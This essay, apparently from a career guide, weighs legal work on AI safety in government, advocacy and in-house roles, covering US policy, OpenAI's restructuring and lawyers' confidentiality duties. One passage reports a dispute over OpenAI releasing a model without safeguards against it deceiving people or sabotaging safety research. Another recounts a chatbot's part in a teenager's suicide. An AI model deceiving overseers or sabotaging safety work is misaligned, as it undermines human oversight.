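A government lawyer serves the government's policy, which may be to build AI faster. On 5 February 2025, Pam Bondi, then the US attorney general, wrote in *General Policy Regarding Zealous Advocacy on Behalf of the United States* that the president sets the interests of the United States and that the Justice Department's lawyers must zealously defend them. The department can discipline or dismiss a lawyer who, because of personal political views or judgements, refuses to sign a brief, appear in court or make good-faith arguments for the administration, or who otherwise "delays or impedes" the department's mission. Previously, according to Lawfare, the department had widely allowed lawyers to decline such work on moral grounds.

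For AI, the conflict between safety and the client's policy became sharper on 9 January 2026, when Bondi created a task force of Justice Department lawyers. The department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) makes it their "sole responsibility" to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy of minimal regulation. They may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is overridden by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. Members come from existing parts of the department, including its Civil Division and the Solicitor General's office, so someone who joined the Civil Division for other work could end up helping to challenge the kind of law they had hoped to strengthen.

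The Justice Department has done little in court against state AI laws so far, and none of it appears to concern catastrophic risk. In April 2026 the department moved to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on "algorithmic discrimination". It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in how their products affect people of different races and sexes. This appeared to be the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the executive order behind the task force, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. The department didn't immediately answer when Axios asked whether the case was part of the task force's work (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). Colorado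 had repealed the law by July (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026).

In August the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). It filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the federal government's view without making the government a party to the case (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). There is no sign yet of a federal suit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois act.

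Such a suit would also take time. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* describes a process in which the Commerce Department refers a state law to the task force, the Justice Department sues, and a court then has to block the law. According to Baker Botts, an AI company's duties stay the same until a judge rules, although StateScoop describes the 2025 executive order as a ban on states enforcing their AI laws.

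Defenders of government work reply that lawyers can choose their office carefully. Bondi's 2025 memorandum applies only to the Justice Department, and even there the work varies. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department set up a separate task force in November 2026 to coordinate civil and criminal enforcement involving AI. But moving to another federal agency gives only partial protection. Executive Order 14215, also from February 2025, bars every executive branch employee from presenting a view of the law as the United States' position if it contradicts the president or the attorney general.

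Another reply is that lawyers can do a lot before their superiors settle on a position. The memorandum covers good-faith arguments, so a lawyer can still warn that an argument is hopeless or that a draft order would fail in court. In practice, that depends on whether superiors want to hear it. Pierga (2026), in *Do or Be Dismissed*, quotes Sean Coffey, a former general counsel of the Navy, who thinks the policy will suppress the ordinary back-and-forth that helps lawyers reach the right result. Pierga also describes how the department dismissed Erez Reuveni, a senior immigration lawyer, after he admitted to a federal judge that the government had deported a man by mistake. Because he made that admission in court, the case is weaker evidence about private advice, but his colleagues almost certainly saw that candor could get them dismissed.

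Lawyers can also resign. By July 2025, 69 of the roughly 110 lawyers in the Federal Programs Branch, which defends the administration's policies in court, had left voluntarily, according to Pierga. Departures on that scale can make a policy harder to defend, but six months later the Justice Department still had enough staff to create its AI task force. One resignation would probably do much less, and would leave the decision to colleagues who care less about safety.

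The best reply is that lawyers can work for a state. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has joined a bipartisan coalition against federal legislation that would restrict states' own AI safeguards. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI development comprehensively, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). A safety-minded lawyer in one of those offices would currently be working in line with the office's policy. But each attorney general sets that policy, and a successor might prefer to spend the same staff time on scams or children's privacy.

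### Comparing the offices

The public bodies a lawyer might join differ most in what they can make a developer do.

| Office | Power over developers | Typical legal work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Can require an export licence before foreigners use a model | Drafting directives and licence conditions | Priorities change with the administration |
| US Justice Department | Can sue or prosecute under existing federal law | Litigation, including against state AI laws | Can dismiss lawyers who refuse a case |
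| State attorneys general | Can subpoena records and ask courts for penalties and orders | Investigations, settlements and trials | Congress or a federal court could override the state law |
| New York's RAISE Act office | Can make rules and collect disclosure statements | Drafting rules and reviewing filings | Must justify any extra reporting duty |
| EU AI Office | Can demand information; the Commission can fine a model's maker | Information requests, findings and binding commitments | Companies can challenge its decisions in court |
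| UK AI Security Institute | None; developers cooperate voluntarily | Agreements on access and confidentiality | A developer can refuse |

California and New York have both built specialist AI teams. *California Just Built an AI Enforcement Unit* (Ho, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an AI oversight programme in February 2026, with investigators, legal staff and subpoena power. New York's AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit followed in November, headed by Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the attorney general's Economic Justice Division. The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, develop policy proposals and give technical help to other investigations. It also covers digital scams, online safety, chatbots that talk to suicidal users, and intimate images made with AI. StateScoop gives no figure for the unit's staff, so applicants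 should ask how many of its lawyers will spend most of their time on frontier models.

The RAISE Act office in New York's Department of Financial Services suits lawyers who would rather write rules than argue in court. They can affect every large developer operating in the state without first finding a violation.

According to StateScoop, a discussion draft in Congress called the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's model-testing body. State lawmakers oppose the proposal because it would override state AI laws. If it passed in that form, some of the best posts for a safety-minded lawyer could move from Albany and Sacramento to Washington within a year or two.

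The EU AI Office has the strongest formal powers over models. Under the 2024 AI Act, the Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine one that refuses. Lutnick achieved something close to this with a letter, but the European procedure is public and companies know their duties in advance. Most jobs at the Office are open only to citizens of EU countries, which rules out many American lawyers.

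The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models but can't compel a company to hand one over or act on the results. A lawyer there can still make a difference by negotiating the terms of a test, such as which versions of a model the testers see, how long they have, and whether they may publish what they find. A developer that dislikes the terms can refuse the test, so the institute's lawyers have to get as much access as they can without losing its cooperation.

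The offices in California and New York currently look like the best choices for an American lawyer who mainly wants to enforce safety promises. Both have specialist teams and superiors who want to use them. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so a lawyer who joins that winter could help decide how detailed a safety framework must be, before developers and courts settle on a weaker standard.

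## The case for working as an outside advocate

People who favour outside work want to avoid the limits on government and company lawyers. A state's lawyers can use their powers only while the attorney general wants them to, and a company's lawyers can't criticise its releases in public. Advocates choose their clients and causes. They can argue with a developer in the press, as long as they keep their clients' confidences, and can go to court or the legislature when officials do nothing. Supporters also say very few people do this work.

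Tyler Whitmer spent more than 15 years as a commercial litigator at the law firm Quinn Emanuel before founding Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) in 2024. The Berkman Klein Center's *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Whitmer, describes LASST as the first impact-litigation nonprofit dedicated to the safe development of AI. Impact litigation means choosing lawsuits for their effect on people outside the case, usually by getting a court to settle a disputed rule. The argument for suing now is that judges are only beginning to decide how older law applies to chatbots and autonomous agents, so an early ruling could shape the duties of developers that nobody has sued.

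### Incentives and the shortage of advocates

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress, makes the broadest case for advocacy in *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025). A chief executive who releases a model too early gets much of the profit and glory, while strangers suffer most of the harm from a disaster. In Green-Lowe's view, researchers already understand this problem well enough. Fixing it means changing what companies gain and lose by taking risks, and the companies will fight that, so political effort is the scarce resource.

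Green-Lowe used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles to count the people working on US AI governance, and found the equivalent of about 202 full-time researchers and about 56 advocates. That is between three and four researchers for every advocate, and Green-Lowe thinks the ratio should be reversed. Research on AI governance mostly helps by making advocates more effective, so until there are many more advocates to use it, another person would help more by doing advocacy than research.

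Green-Lowe had a stake in the answer, because the first post in the series asked readers to donate to the centre, which later closed for lack of money. The count is also a poor guide for lawyers. It sorted people by job titles such as "government relations associate" and "communications director", so it measures the supply of lobbyists and publicists much better than the supply of litigators.

A separate career review, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy*, also supports this path, citing a survey in which AI safety leaders picked advocacy as the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance. But the reviewers recommend the career only to people especially well suited to it. They warn that jobs are still scarce, that outside events can ruin a campaign, and that several groups usually claim credit for the same success. They also think it is easier to move from government into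 advocacy than the reverse.

Outside lawsuits can also give lawyers inside the companies more influence. Green-Lowe's list of people who might stop a reckless release includes the company's defence lawyer, who can warn that the release could lead to an expensive lawsuit. Executives have little reason to heed that warning unless somebody outside the company is able and willing to sue.

### What an advocate can file

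Advocates have the most power when they sue on behalf of an injured client. Once a judge lets the case go ahead, the client's lawyers can demand internal documents and question executives under oath, which they can't do through letters or press campaigns. But they need a client who has already been hurt by an AI product and enough money to keep the case going for years. They often also need to work at a small firm or a nonprofit, since many big firms represent AI companies and can't act against them.

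Anyone can file a public-records request, at almost no cost, for an agency's contracts or its emails with a developer. The most useful documents about dangerous models are harder to get, because SB 53 exempts incident reports, companies' assessments of risk from internal use, and employees' warnings from California's Public Records Act. Federal agencies can also withhold trade secrets and confidential business information. An advocate is therefore more likely to learn how an agency dealt with a company than what went wrong with a model.

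Drafting bills takes longer but can have a wider effect. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required safety testing before release and made developers liable for certain harms. Encode and the Secure AI Project helped get it through the legislature in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it and asked a panel for another approach. The panel suggested transparency and whistleblower protections, which became the core of SB 53. According to 80,000 Hours, SB 53 kept much of the first bill's coalition and drafting, but its sponsors dropped mandatory outside audits and covered only the largest companies to help it pass. Illinois has since put an audit requirement into its own act. Work on a failed bill can therefore influence laws years later and in other states, which makes any one drafter's contribution very hard to trace.

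A petition to an attorney general is a letter explaining why the official has the power to act and should use it. The official doesn't have to reply. If the office agrees, though, state lawyers can subpoena records that the advocate couldn't get.

### Why it is hard to sue over a future catastrophe

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means showing that they have suffered or are about to suffer a concrete injury, that the defendant caused it, and that a court order would help. Suppose an advocate wants to block the release of a model because experts give it a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe. Nobody has been injured yet, and no plaintiff can show that they in particular would be among the victims. By the time someone could, a court order would be too late to prevent the harm.

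The Supreme Court has been strict about when people can sue over a risk of harm. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists sued because they feared that the US government would intercept their calls with foreign contacts. The court ruled that they couldn't sue because the interception was not "certainly impending", even though some had spent money to avoid it. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit-reporting company had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists. The court let 1,853 of them claim damages for the false label because the company had sent their reports to other businesses. The rest couldn't, because they had faced only a risk that the company would send theirs. People suing over a dangerous AI model that hasn't hurt anyone would probably face the same obstacle.

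Each way around the problem has a drawback. An advocate can represent someone with a smaller injury caused by the same careless practice, but the case will then be about that injury. State courts don't have to follow the federal rule, but California's Unfair Competition Law lets a private person sue only after losing money or property. Attorneys general can enforce the same law without meeting that condition, which is a large part of why advocates spend so much time trying to persuade them.

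The attorney general normally goes to court on behalf of a charity's beneficiaries, who may be the whole public. In the interview *Judge plants a legal time bomb under OpenAI*, nonprofit-law specialist Rose Chan Loui said that a judge who thought an attorney general was holding back for political reasons could appoint a "special interest party" instead. Advocates could hardly count on such an appointment when OpenAI announced plans to restructure, so they wrote to the attorneys general.

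### The fight over OpenAI's structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a legal duty to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control to raise capital. In December 2024 it proposed ending that control and having a public benefit corporation run the business. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would keep some shares and fund work in health care, education and science.

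In April 2025 LASST helped to organise a coalition that asked the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, to stop the company's plan to change its nonprofit structure. Semafor's *Law experts, former employees push to stop OpenAI's nonprofit structure change* reported more than 30 signatories, including Nobel laureates and former OpenAI staff.

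*An Open Letter* (Not For Private Gain, 2025) argued from the nonprofit's founding documents that building AGI was only a means to its charitable purpose, so its directors couldn't give up control of the company merely because investors wanted them to. The directors owed the public a duty that the two attorneys general could enforce. Under the new structure, only shareholders could sue over the company's balance between profit and public benefit, and they would mostly want more profit. The attorneys general had their own reason to object, because approving the plan would have removed most of their authority over one of the world's leading AI developers.

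OpenAI announced in May that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Whitmer warned in 80,000 Hours' *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin* that the nonprofit might still lose voting control and the states their oversight. The coalition wrote again that month. In October both attorneys general agreed not to oppose a restructuring on negotiated terms.

The April letter listed six safeguards that the original plan threatened. The October outcome kept some of them.

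| Safeguard | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The charitable mission comes before profit | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Leaders owe the public a duty that attorneys general can enforce | No | Yes for the nonprofit's directors, who now control less of the business |
| Investors' profits have a cap | Reportedly no | No; the nonprofit holds 26% and may receive more shares |
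| Most directors are independent | No commitment | Yes, but the company's board judges who is independent |
| The nonprofit governs AGI | Not by default | No |
| OpenAI will stop competing with, and help, a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI | No commitment | The company must publish the charter containing this promise |

The safety terms matter most to a lawyer worried about catastrophe. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Senior executives must be available to meet state officials every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before consenting to changes such as a new mission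 or a sale of control, and the state can hire experts at its expense to review them.

These terms are weaker than they appear. Under the memorandum, the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases, so the state preserved an existing power. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the boards of the nonprofit and the company had the same members with one exception, and OpenAI had not published the document that set out the committee's exact powers. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must not sit on the company's board. The nonprofit will also receive extra shares if the company's share price rises tenfold within 15 years, which could tempt its directors to favour speed. Critics thought the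 deal had many gaps, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

In an 80,000 Hours interview, *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die* (2025), Whitmer judged the outcome far better than the December plan, arguably better than the neglect that came before it, and bad compared with what OpenAI's founders had promised. He thought the worst loss was control of AGI, which OpenAI can now sell like any other product and Microsoft can also commercialise until 2032. He also worried that the committee's four part-time members had no staff of their own and might lack the nerve to block a product worth billions.

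### How much of this the advocates caused

Whitmer's letters may well have "helped secure major concessions", as the announcement of his talk says, but both states were already paying attention. When Attorney General Bonta announced the deal, he said that his office had been investigating for a year and a half (his statement is reproduced in TipRanks' *California AG says will not oppose OpenAI's recapitalization plan*), which means the investigation began about a year before the April letter. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, had filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI around the turn of the year, saying that she was reviewing the matter.

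Nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations also applied pressure with a petition on 9 April 2025. OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). When OpenAI changed its plan in May, it credited discussions with civic leaders and both attorneys general, but didn't say which discussions had led to the change.

Whitmer was more cautious than the announcement, saying that nobody would ever really know how much the outside pressure had mattered. He thought outside advocates had helped by encouraging the officials to take on a rich opponent and by explaining to busy state lawyers why dull questions of corporate governance might matter a great deal if AGI arrived. His most specific evidence was the word "primacy", which the coalition had used about the mission and which he recalled seeing in one of the two agreements. California's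 memorandum doesn't contain the word, so he may have been thinking of Delaware's, but one unusual word would be slight evidence in any case.

The safest conclusion is that the coalition gave the officials a usable argument before OpenAI changed its plans, and that some of the final terms match what the coalition asked for. Only the attorneys general could threaten to block the deal. Still, the stakes were high enough that if a few lawyers raised the chance of getting the safety terms by even five percentage points, their time was probably well spent.

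Musk sought more in court and got nothing. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, and he sued in 2024, accusing Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its charitable purpose. He wanted both men removed, the for-profit dismantled and up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that after a three-week trial, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed. He had known about the conduct for more than the three years the law allowed, so the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

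Musk's lawyer promised an appeal. The judge suggested it would be hard to win because the timing was a question of fact, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk was also an awkward advocate for the cause because his company xAI competes with OpenAI, whose lawyers told the jury that he was trying to hurt a rival. OpenAI also cited that history as its reason for sending subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticised it.

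### Defending California's training-data law

Musk's company is also the plaintiff in *xAI v. Bonta*, in which LASST is helping to defend California's AB 2013. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the data used to train their models. xAI claims this violates its right to free speech. A trial judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states.

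LASST filed an amicus brief for itself and 28 scholars and civil society groups. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) summarises their argument, which compares summaries of what went into a model to nutrition labels. Courts are lenient towards laws that make a business state plain, uncontroversial facts about its product, as long as the requirement serves a legitimate purpose and isn't too burdensome. The group pointed out that xAI had already published its summary without apparent harm, and that buyers have no other way to learn what went into a model.

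The appeal was still pending in July 2026. If the judges treated a factual summary of training data as compelled opinion, developers could try the same argument against the safety frameworks and incident reports that SB 53 requires.

LASST's effect on the case will be hard to see. California's lawyers are already defending the law, and told the court that it served "an important governmental interest", according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. If the state wins, it might have won without LASST's brief. The brief's effect would be clearest if the judges adopted a point that the state had left out, such as a fuller account of how AI companies benefit when customers know less than the companies do.

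### When the client wants to settle

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* shows what a lawsuit for an injured client can achieve. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. That October, she sued Character.AI's maker, its founders and Google. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling allowed Garcia's lawyers to argue that the chatbot was a defective product, an approach that lawyers for other families could also try.

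In January 2026 Garcia and the companies agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. No jury heard the evidence, and no appeals court decided whether a chatbot's words count as speech. Character.AI had already announced in October 2025 that it would stop letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. But it was also facing other lawsuits and pressure from regulators, so the change can't be attributed to Garcia's case alone.

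An advocate might regret that outcome, but the client decides whether to settle, and under the Model Rules the lawyer must tell the client about every serious offer. Suppose a developer offers a dismissed safety researcher $1.5 million now in return for silence. The alternative is a trial in two years with a 40% chance of winning $3 million, worth $1.2 million on average before counting the delay and the strain. The trial would also make the company's test results public. That may be why the lawyer took the case, but it can't justify advising the client to refuse. The lawyer can say that the case matters to other people and ask whether the client cares about that, but must also say plainly that the offer is better for the client.

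Civil-rights lawyers have for decades faced conflicts between their own aims and their clients' interests. Derrick Bell's *Serving Two Masters* (1976) argued that lawyers in school desegregation cases had kept fighting for racially balanced schools when many of the Black parents they represented wanted better schools. A company can also exploit such a conflict through a settlement offer. In *Evans v. Jeff D.* (1986), the Supreme Court let defendants in a civil-rights case offer the clients nearly everything they wanted if their lawyers waived their fees. The lawyer also had to present that offer to the clients.

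Advocates can reduce the conflict early by explaining at the first meeting that they hope for a public ruling, and by looking for clients who want one too. But a client may change their mind, and an agreement that took away the right to settle wouldn't be enforceable. An organisation that has itself been harmed can be a steadier client than a grieving parent or someone without a salary. Under the rules, a settlement also can't stop the lawyer from representing other people against the same company, even if it stops the first client from talking.

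### Precedents, parties and donors

Lawyers who prefer government or company work worry that a badly chosen lawsuit could leave everyone worse off. If an appeals court rejects a weak claim in broad language, stronger claims may fail later. When advocates start the case, this risk is a good reason to wait for clear facts and a sympathetic client. It matters much less in a case like *xAI v. Bonta*, where the developer sued first and the court will set a precedent whether or not advocates take part. Musk's defeat did less damage than it might have, because a finding that he sued too late doesn't decide what OpenAI owed the public.

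Advocacy may also turn AI safety into one party's cause. Some people in the field think this began when advocates worked with the Biden administration on its 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked on returning to office. To avoid this, Green-Lowe insists on sponsors from both parties for every bill. There is still room for that approach, since 51% of voters in a Washington Post poll cited by 80,000 Hours trusted neither party to handle AI. Litigators have less control than lobbyists over how partisan their work appears, because a defence of a Californian law can look partisan whoever writes it. They can still find conservative co-signers and bring similar arguments in Republican states.

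Most advocates also depend on donors. Donations to groups that mainly lobby aren't tax-deductible in the United States, which makes that work harder to fund than research or litigation by a charity. Donors can have their own interests, and a group whose largest funder had close ties to one developer might hesitate to sue it. The Model Rules forbid anyone who pays for a client's lawyer to interfere with the lawyer's judgement in that case, but a donor can still decline to fund the next one. Before joining a group, a lawyer could ask who funds it, whether any funder owns shares in a developer, and whether the group has enough money to finish a three-year lawsuit.

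## What a lawyer owes the client and when safety can override it

An advocate who objects to a client's plans can usually decline the case. In-house counsel has only one client and hears about its riskiest plans because executives expect a lawyer to keep what they say confidential. A safety-minded lawyer considering an in-house job needs to know what they could do if the company chose to take a risk they thought unacceptable.

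Suppose a large developer in California has promised in its published safety framework that outside evaluators will test every new model's hacking ability before release. On Wednesday its counsel learns that the evaluators haven't finished, that executives plan to release the model on Friday anyway, and that nobody has changed the framework.

### Five views of loyalty

Monroe Freedman gave the classic defence of zealous advocacy in *Professional Responsibility of the Criminal Defense Lawyer* (1966). He argued that a defence lawyer may cross-examine a truthful witness to make the testimony look unreliable, and may even call a client who intends to lie. A defendant who doubts the lawyer will keep a secret will hold back facts the lawyer needs. By the same reasoning, if counsel reported the missing test to the state, engineers would stop telling lawyers about missing tests. The Association of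 Corporate Counsel, which represents in-house lawyers, makes the related argument that prosecuting them for good-faith advice would leave executives with less guidance.

Freedman was writing about people facing prison, and he thought lawyers are morally accountable for the clients they choose. He would probably tell someone worried about AI catastrophe to think hard before joining a developer and then serve it fully. But even he let a lawyer reveal a confidence to prevent imminent danger to human life, in a code he drafted for a trial lawyers' foundation.

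Stephen Pepper extended the case for client service to business work in *The Lawyer's Amoral Ethical Role* (1986). He argued that most people can't use the law without a lawyer, so if lawyers refused to help with lawful plans they disliked, they would be using their private morals to decide who got the benefit of laws that other people had voted for. Under Pepper's approach, counsel would explain the law, tell the executives frankly if the release looks reckless, and then help with whatever the law allows.

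Pepper saw a difficulty for his own position because many lawyers treat law as a prediction of what officials will do. He imagined a factory whose lawyer knows that inspectors rarely visit and overlook small violations. A developer's lawyer could likewise tell executives that California has never publicly enforced SB 53 and that the law's fines are small. That advice would be accurate, but it would encourage them to treat the fine as a cost of releasing early.

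In *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), David Luban denied that a lawyer's role excuses helping a client do something legal but wrong. The excuse is strongest in criminal defence, where one person faces the power of the state, and much weaker for a large corporation. Luban used the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision, to argue that confidentiality shouldn't protect a company that hides a deadly danger. On that view, an AI developer's lawyer should argue hard against an unsafe release and, if lives were really at stake, might be morally right to break the confidentiality rule and accept the punishment.

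William Simon's *Ethical Discretion in Lawyering* (1988) argues that lawyers should do whatever seems most likely to promote justice in the circumstances. By justice he meant the legal merits, including a statute's purpose, rather than the lawyer's private morals. Simon would therefore refuse to help with a clever reading of the framework that defeated the reason for making developers keep their promises. His *Duties to Organizational Clients* (2016) warns against the "Managerialist Fallacy" of treating senior managers as the client. If a chief executive tells counsel that "the client" wants to ship on Friday, counsel should ask whether the directors know about the test.

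Bradley Wendel argues in *Lawyers and Fidelity to Law* (2010) that people who disagree deeply about morality need law to settle what they may do to each other. On his view, a lawyer owes loyalty to the client's legal entitlements, which are narrower than the client's interests and don't depend on the lawyer's conscience. Counsel must not treat the framework as an obstacle to get around. But if executives lawfully amend it, Wendel's argument gives counsel little reason to obstruct them, since California considered a stricter law and did not enact it.

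Wendel's view is the easiest to follow inside a company, because it requires roughly what the conduct rules require. It is less convincing where the law has barely begun to deal with a danger. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) states in its findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to the risks, so legislators evidently didn't think the written duties would be enough.

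### If the release breaks the law

The Model Rules don't adopt any one of these theories. Under the American Bar Association (ABA) preamble, lawyers should pursue a client's legitimate interests zealously within the law, but the rules do not exhaust the moral considerations they should weigh. That leaves more room for conscience than the Justice Department's memorandum on zeal does. A lawyer can face discipline for disobeying a rule that uses "shall", but should not be punished for declining to act under one that uses "may". Many of the provisions that could help with a dangerous release use "may".

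If the developer releases the model on Friday without changing the framework, it will violate SB 53. Counsel should tell the executives so, because Rule 2.1 requires candid advice. The same rule allows a lawyer to raise moral, economic, social and political considerations, so counsel can also tell them that the release would be wrong. A safety-minded lawyer can routinely give such advice without compromising any duty to the client.

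Rule 1.2(d) forbids a lawyer from advising or assisting conduct the lawyer knows is criminal or fraudulent. Breaking a safety framework isn't a crime under SB 53, which provides only a civil penalty. Fraud becomes an issue when the company describes what it did. Its release report must summarise the steps it took to follow the framework, and counsel can't help write a sentence designed to make customers or investors falsely believe that the evaluators finished.

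California's version, Rule 1.2.1, is stricter. It also covers conduct that the lawyer knows violates any law, so a lawyer there couldn't help carry out the release. The lawyer may still explain the consequences and help the company work out, in good faith, what the law means.

That permission to interpret the law matters because companies seldom agree that they have broken a promise. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the company's own framework required at that risk level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said the safeguards applied only to a model that could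 also work independently over long periods, which it believed this one couldn't do. The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and said the model's release report had clarified it.

The evidence was uncertain, as was the framework's wording. OpenAI told Nolan that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of independence and relied on substitute tests and expert judgement, including that of its internal Safety Advisory Group. The company also wrote in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it lacked definitive evidence that the model reached the high cybersecurity threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the framework was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

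A lawyer at OpenAI who privately agreed with Calvin would have struggled to show that they *knew* the release was unlawful, as Rule 1.2(d) and California's version of it require. They could have done more good months earlier by asking what the sentence meant and rewriting it before a release depended on the answer.

In the worked example the promise is clear, so counsel's next step is to take the matter above the executives. Under Rule 1.13, the client is the company. If counsel knows that an officer intends to break the law in a way likely to cause the company substantial injury, counsel must act in the company's best interest. Usually that means referring the matter upward, and in serious cases to what the D.C. Bar calls the organisation's highest authority, ordinarily its board.

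SB 53's fine would hardly injure a large developer, so counsel would do better to point to the state lawsuits against OpenAI, or to what a jury would think if the untested model later broke into a hospital's network. The duty to report upward covers harm to strangers only when it leads to lawsuits, penalties or lost business for the client.

If the board also refuses to wait, the Model Rules let counsel reveal enough to protect the company from injury, even where the confidentiality rule would normally forbid it. According to the Colorado Bar Association's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client*, the conduct must be "clearly a violation of law" and the lawyer must reasonably believe that substantial injury to the company is reasonably certain. *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client* (2023) excludes information that lawyers learned while investigating an alleged violation for the company or defending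 it against a claim. A litigator who found out about the missing test while answering a state's subpoena would probably have to keep that confidential.

Several places where developers' lawyers work have changed these permissions.

| Conduct rules | Disclosure to prevent death or serious injury | Disclosure to protect the company |
|---|---|---|
| Model Rules | Allowed if the harm is reasonably certain | Allowed under Rule 1.13 |
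| California | Allowed only to prevent a crime likely to cause the harm | No |
| New York | Allowed if the harm is reasonably certain; also allowed to prevent a crime by the client | No separate permission |
| Illinois | Required if the harm is reasonably certain | Allowed under Rule 1.13 |
| District of Columbia | Allowed only to prevent a crime likely to cause the harm | No separate permission |

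California's rule matters most for this career choice because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there. *Drafting Team Report and Recommendation* (Zipser, Brown and colleagues, 2015) quotes an older rule, but the current one still requires a criminal act, and releasing an untested model isn't one. The crime needn't be the client's, though, so a lawyer who learned that a particular user was planning a bombing with the model's help could warn the police. California's test is easier to meet than the Model Rules' in one respect, because the death or injury has to be likely rather than reasonably certain.

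The remaining option is to leave. Under Rule 1.16, a lawyer must withdraw if staying would mean breaking the conduct rules or other law, and may withdraw if the client insists on something the lawyer finds repugnant or fundamentally disagrees with. For in-house counsel, withdrawing from more than one matter usually means resigning. The duty of confidentiality continues after the job ends, so the lawyer can't tell a journalist or the next employer why they left.

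A partial exception applies when the client is using the lawyer's work for a crime or fraud. Under a comment to the Model Rules, the lawyer may then need to give notice of withdrawing from the representation and disown an earlier document. If the lawyer had approved a false release report, disowning it in writing would warn outsiders that something was wrong without telling them what.

### If the company changes its promise first

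If the executives amend the framework on Thursday to remove the outside test, Friday's release may be lawful even though it is just as dangerous as before. SB 53 gives the company 30 days to publish and justify the change.

Counsel should first check that the amendment to the safety framework is valid. SB 53 requires each developer's framework to describe how the developer will revisit and update it, and which internal governance practices will ensure that staff follow it. If the framework gives a safety committee the power to approve changes, a chief executive who edits it without the committee's approval violates the framework rather than amending it. Counsel who had earlier helped write a demanding amendment procedure could insist that the company follow it.

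If the company takes its full 30 days to publish the amendment, anyone who looks up the framework after reading Friday's report will find the old text. Telling those readers only that the developer followed its framework could mislead them, so counsel can reasonably insist that the company publish the amendment with the report. Executives may then decide to wait for the evaluators rather than explain in public why they didn't.

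If they go ahead, counsel has far fewer options. Because the decision is lawful, neither the ban on assisting crime or fraud nor California's wider version applies. Counsel has no duty to take the decision to the board, but a comment to Rule 1.13 lets a lawyer raise any sufficiently important matter there if doing so serves the company. A safety-minded lawyer should know about this permission before taking the job. If the directors approve the release, counsel can help with it or resign, but neither choice would disclose the missing test to the public.

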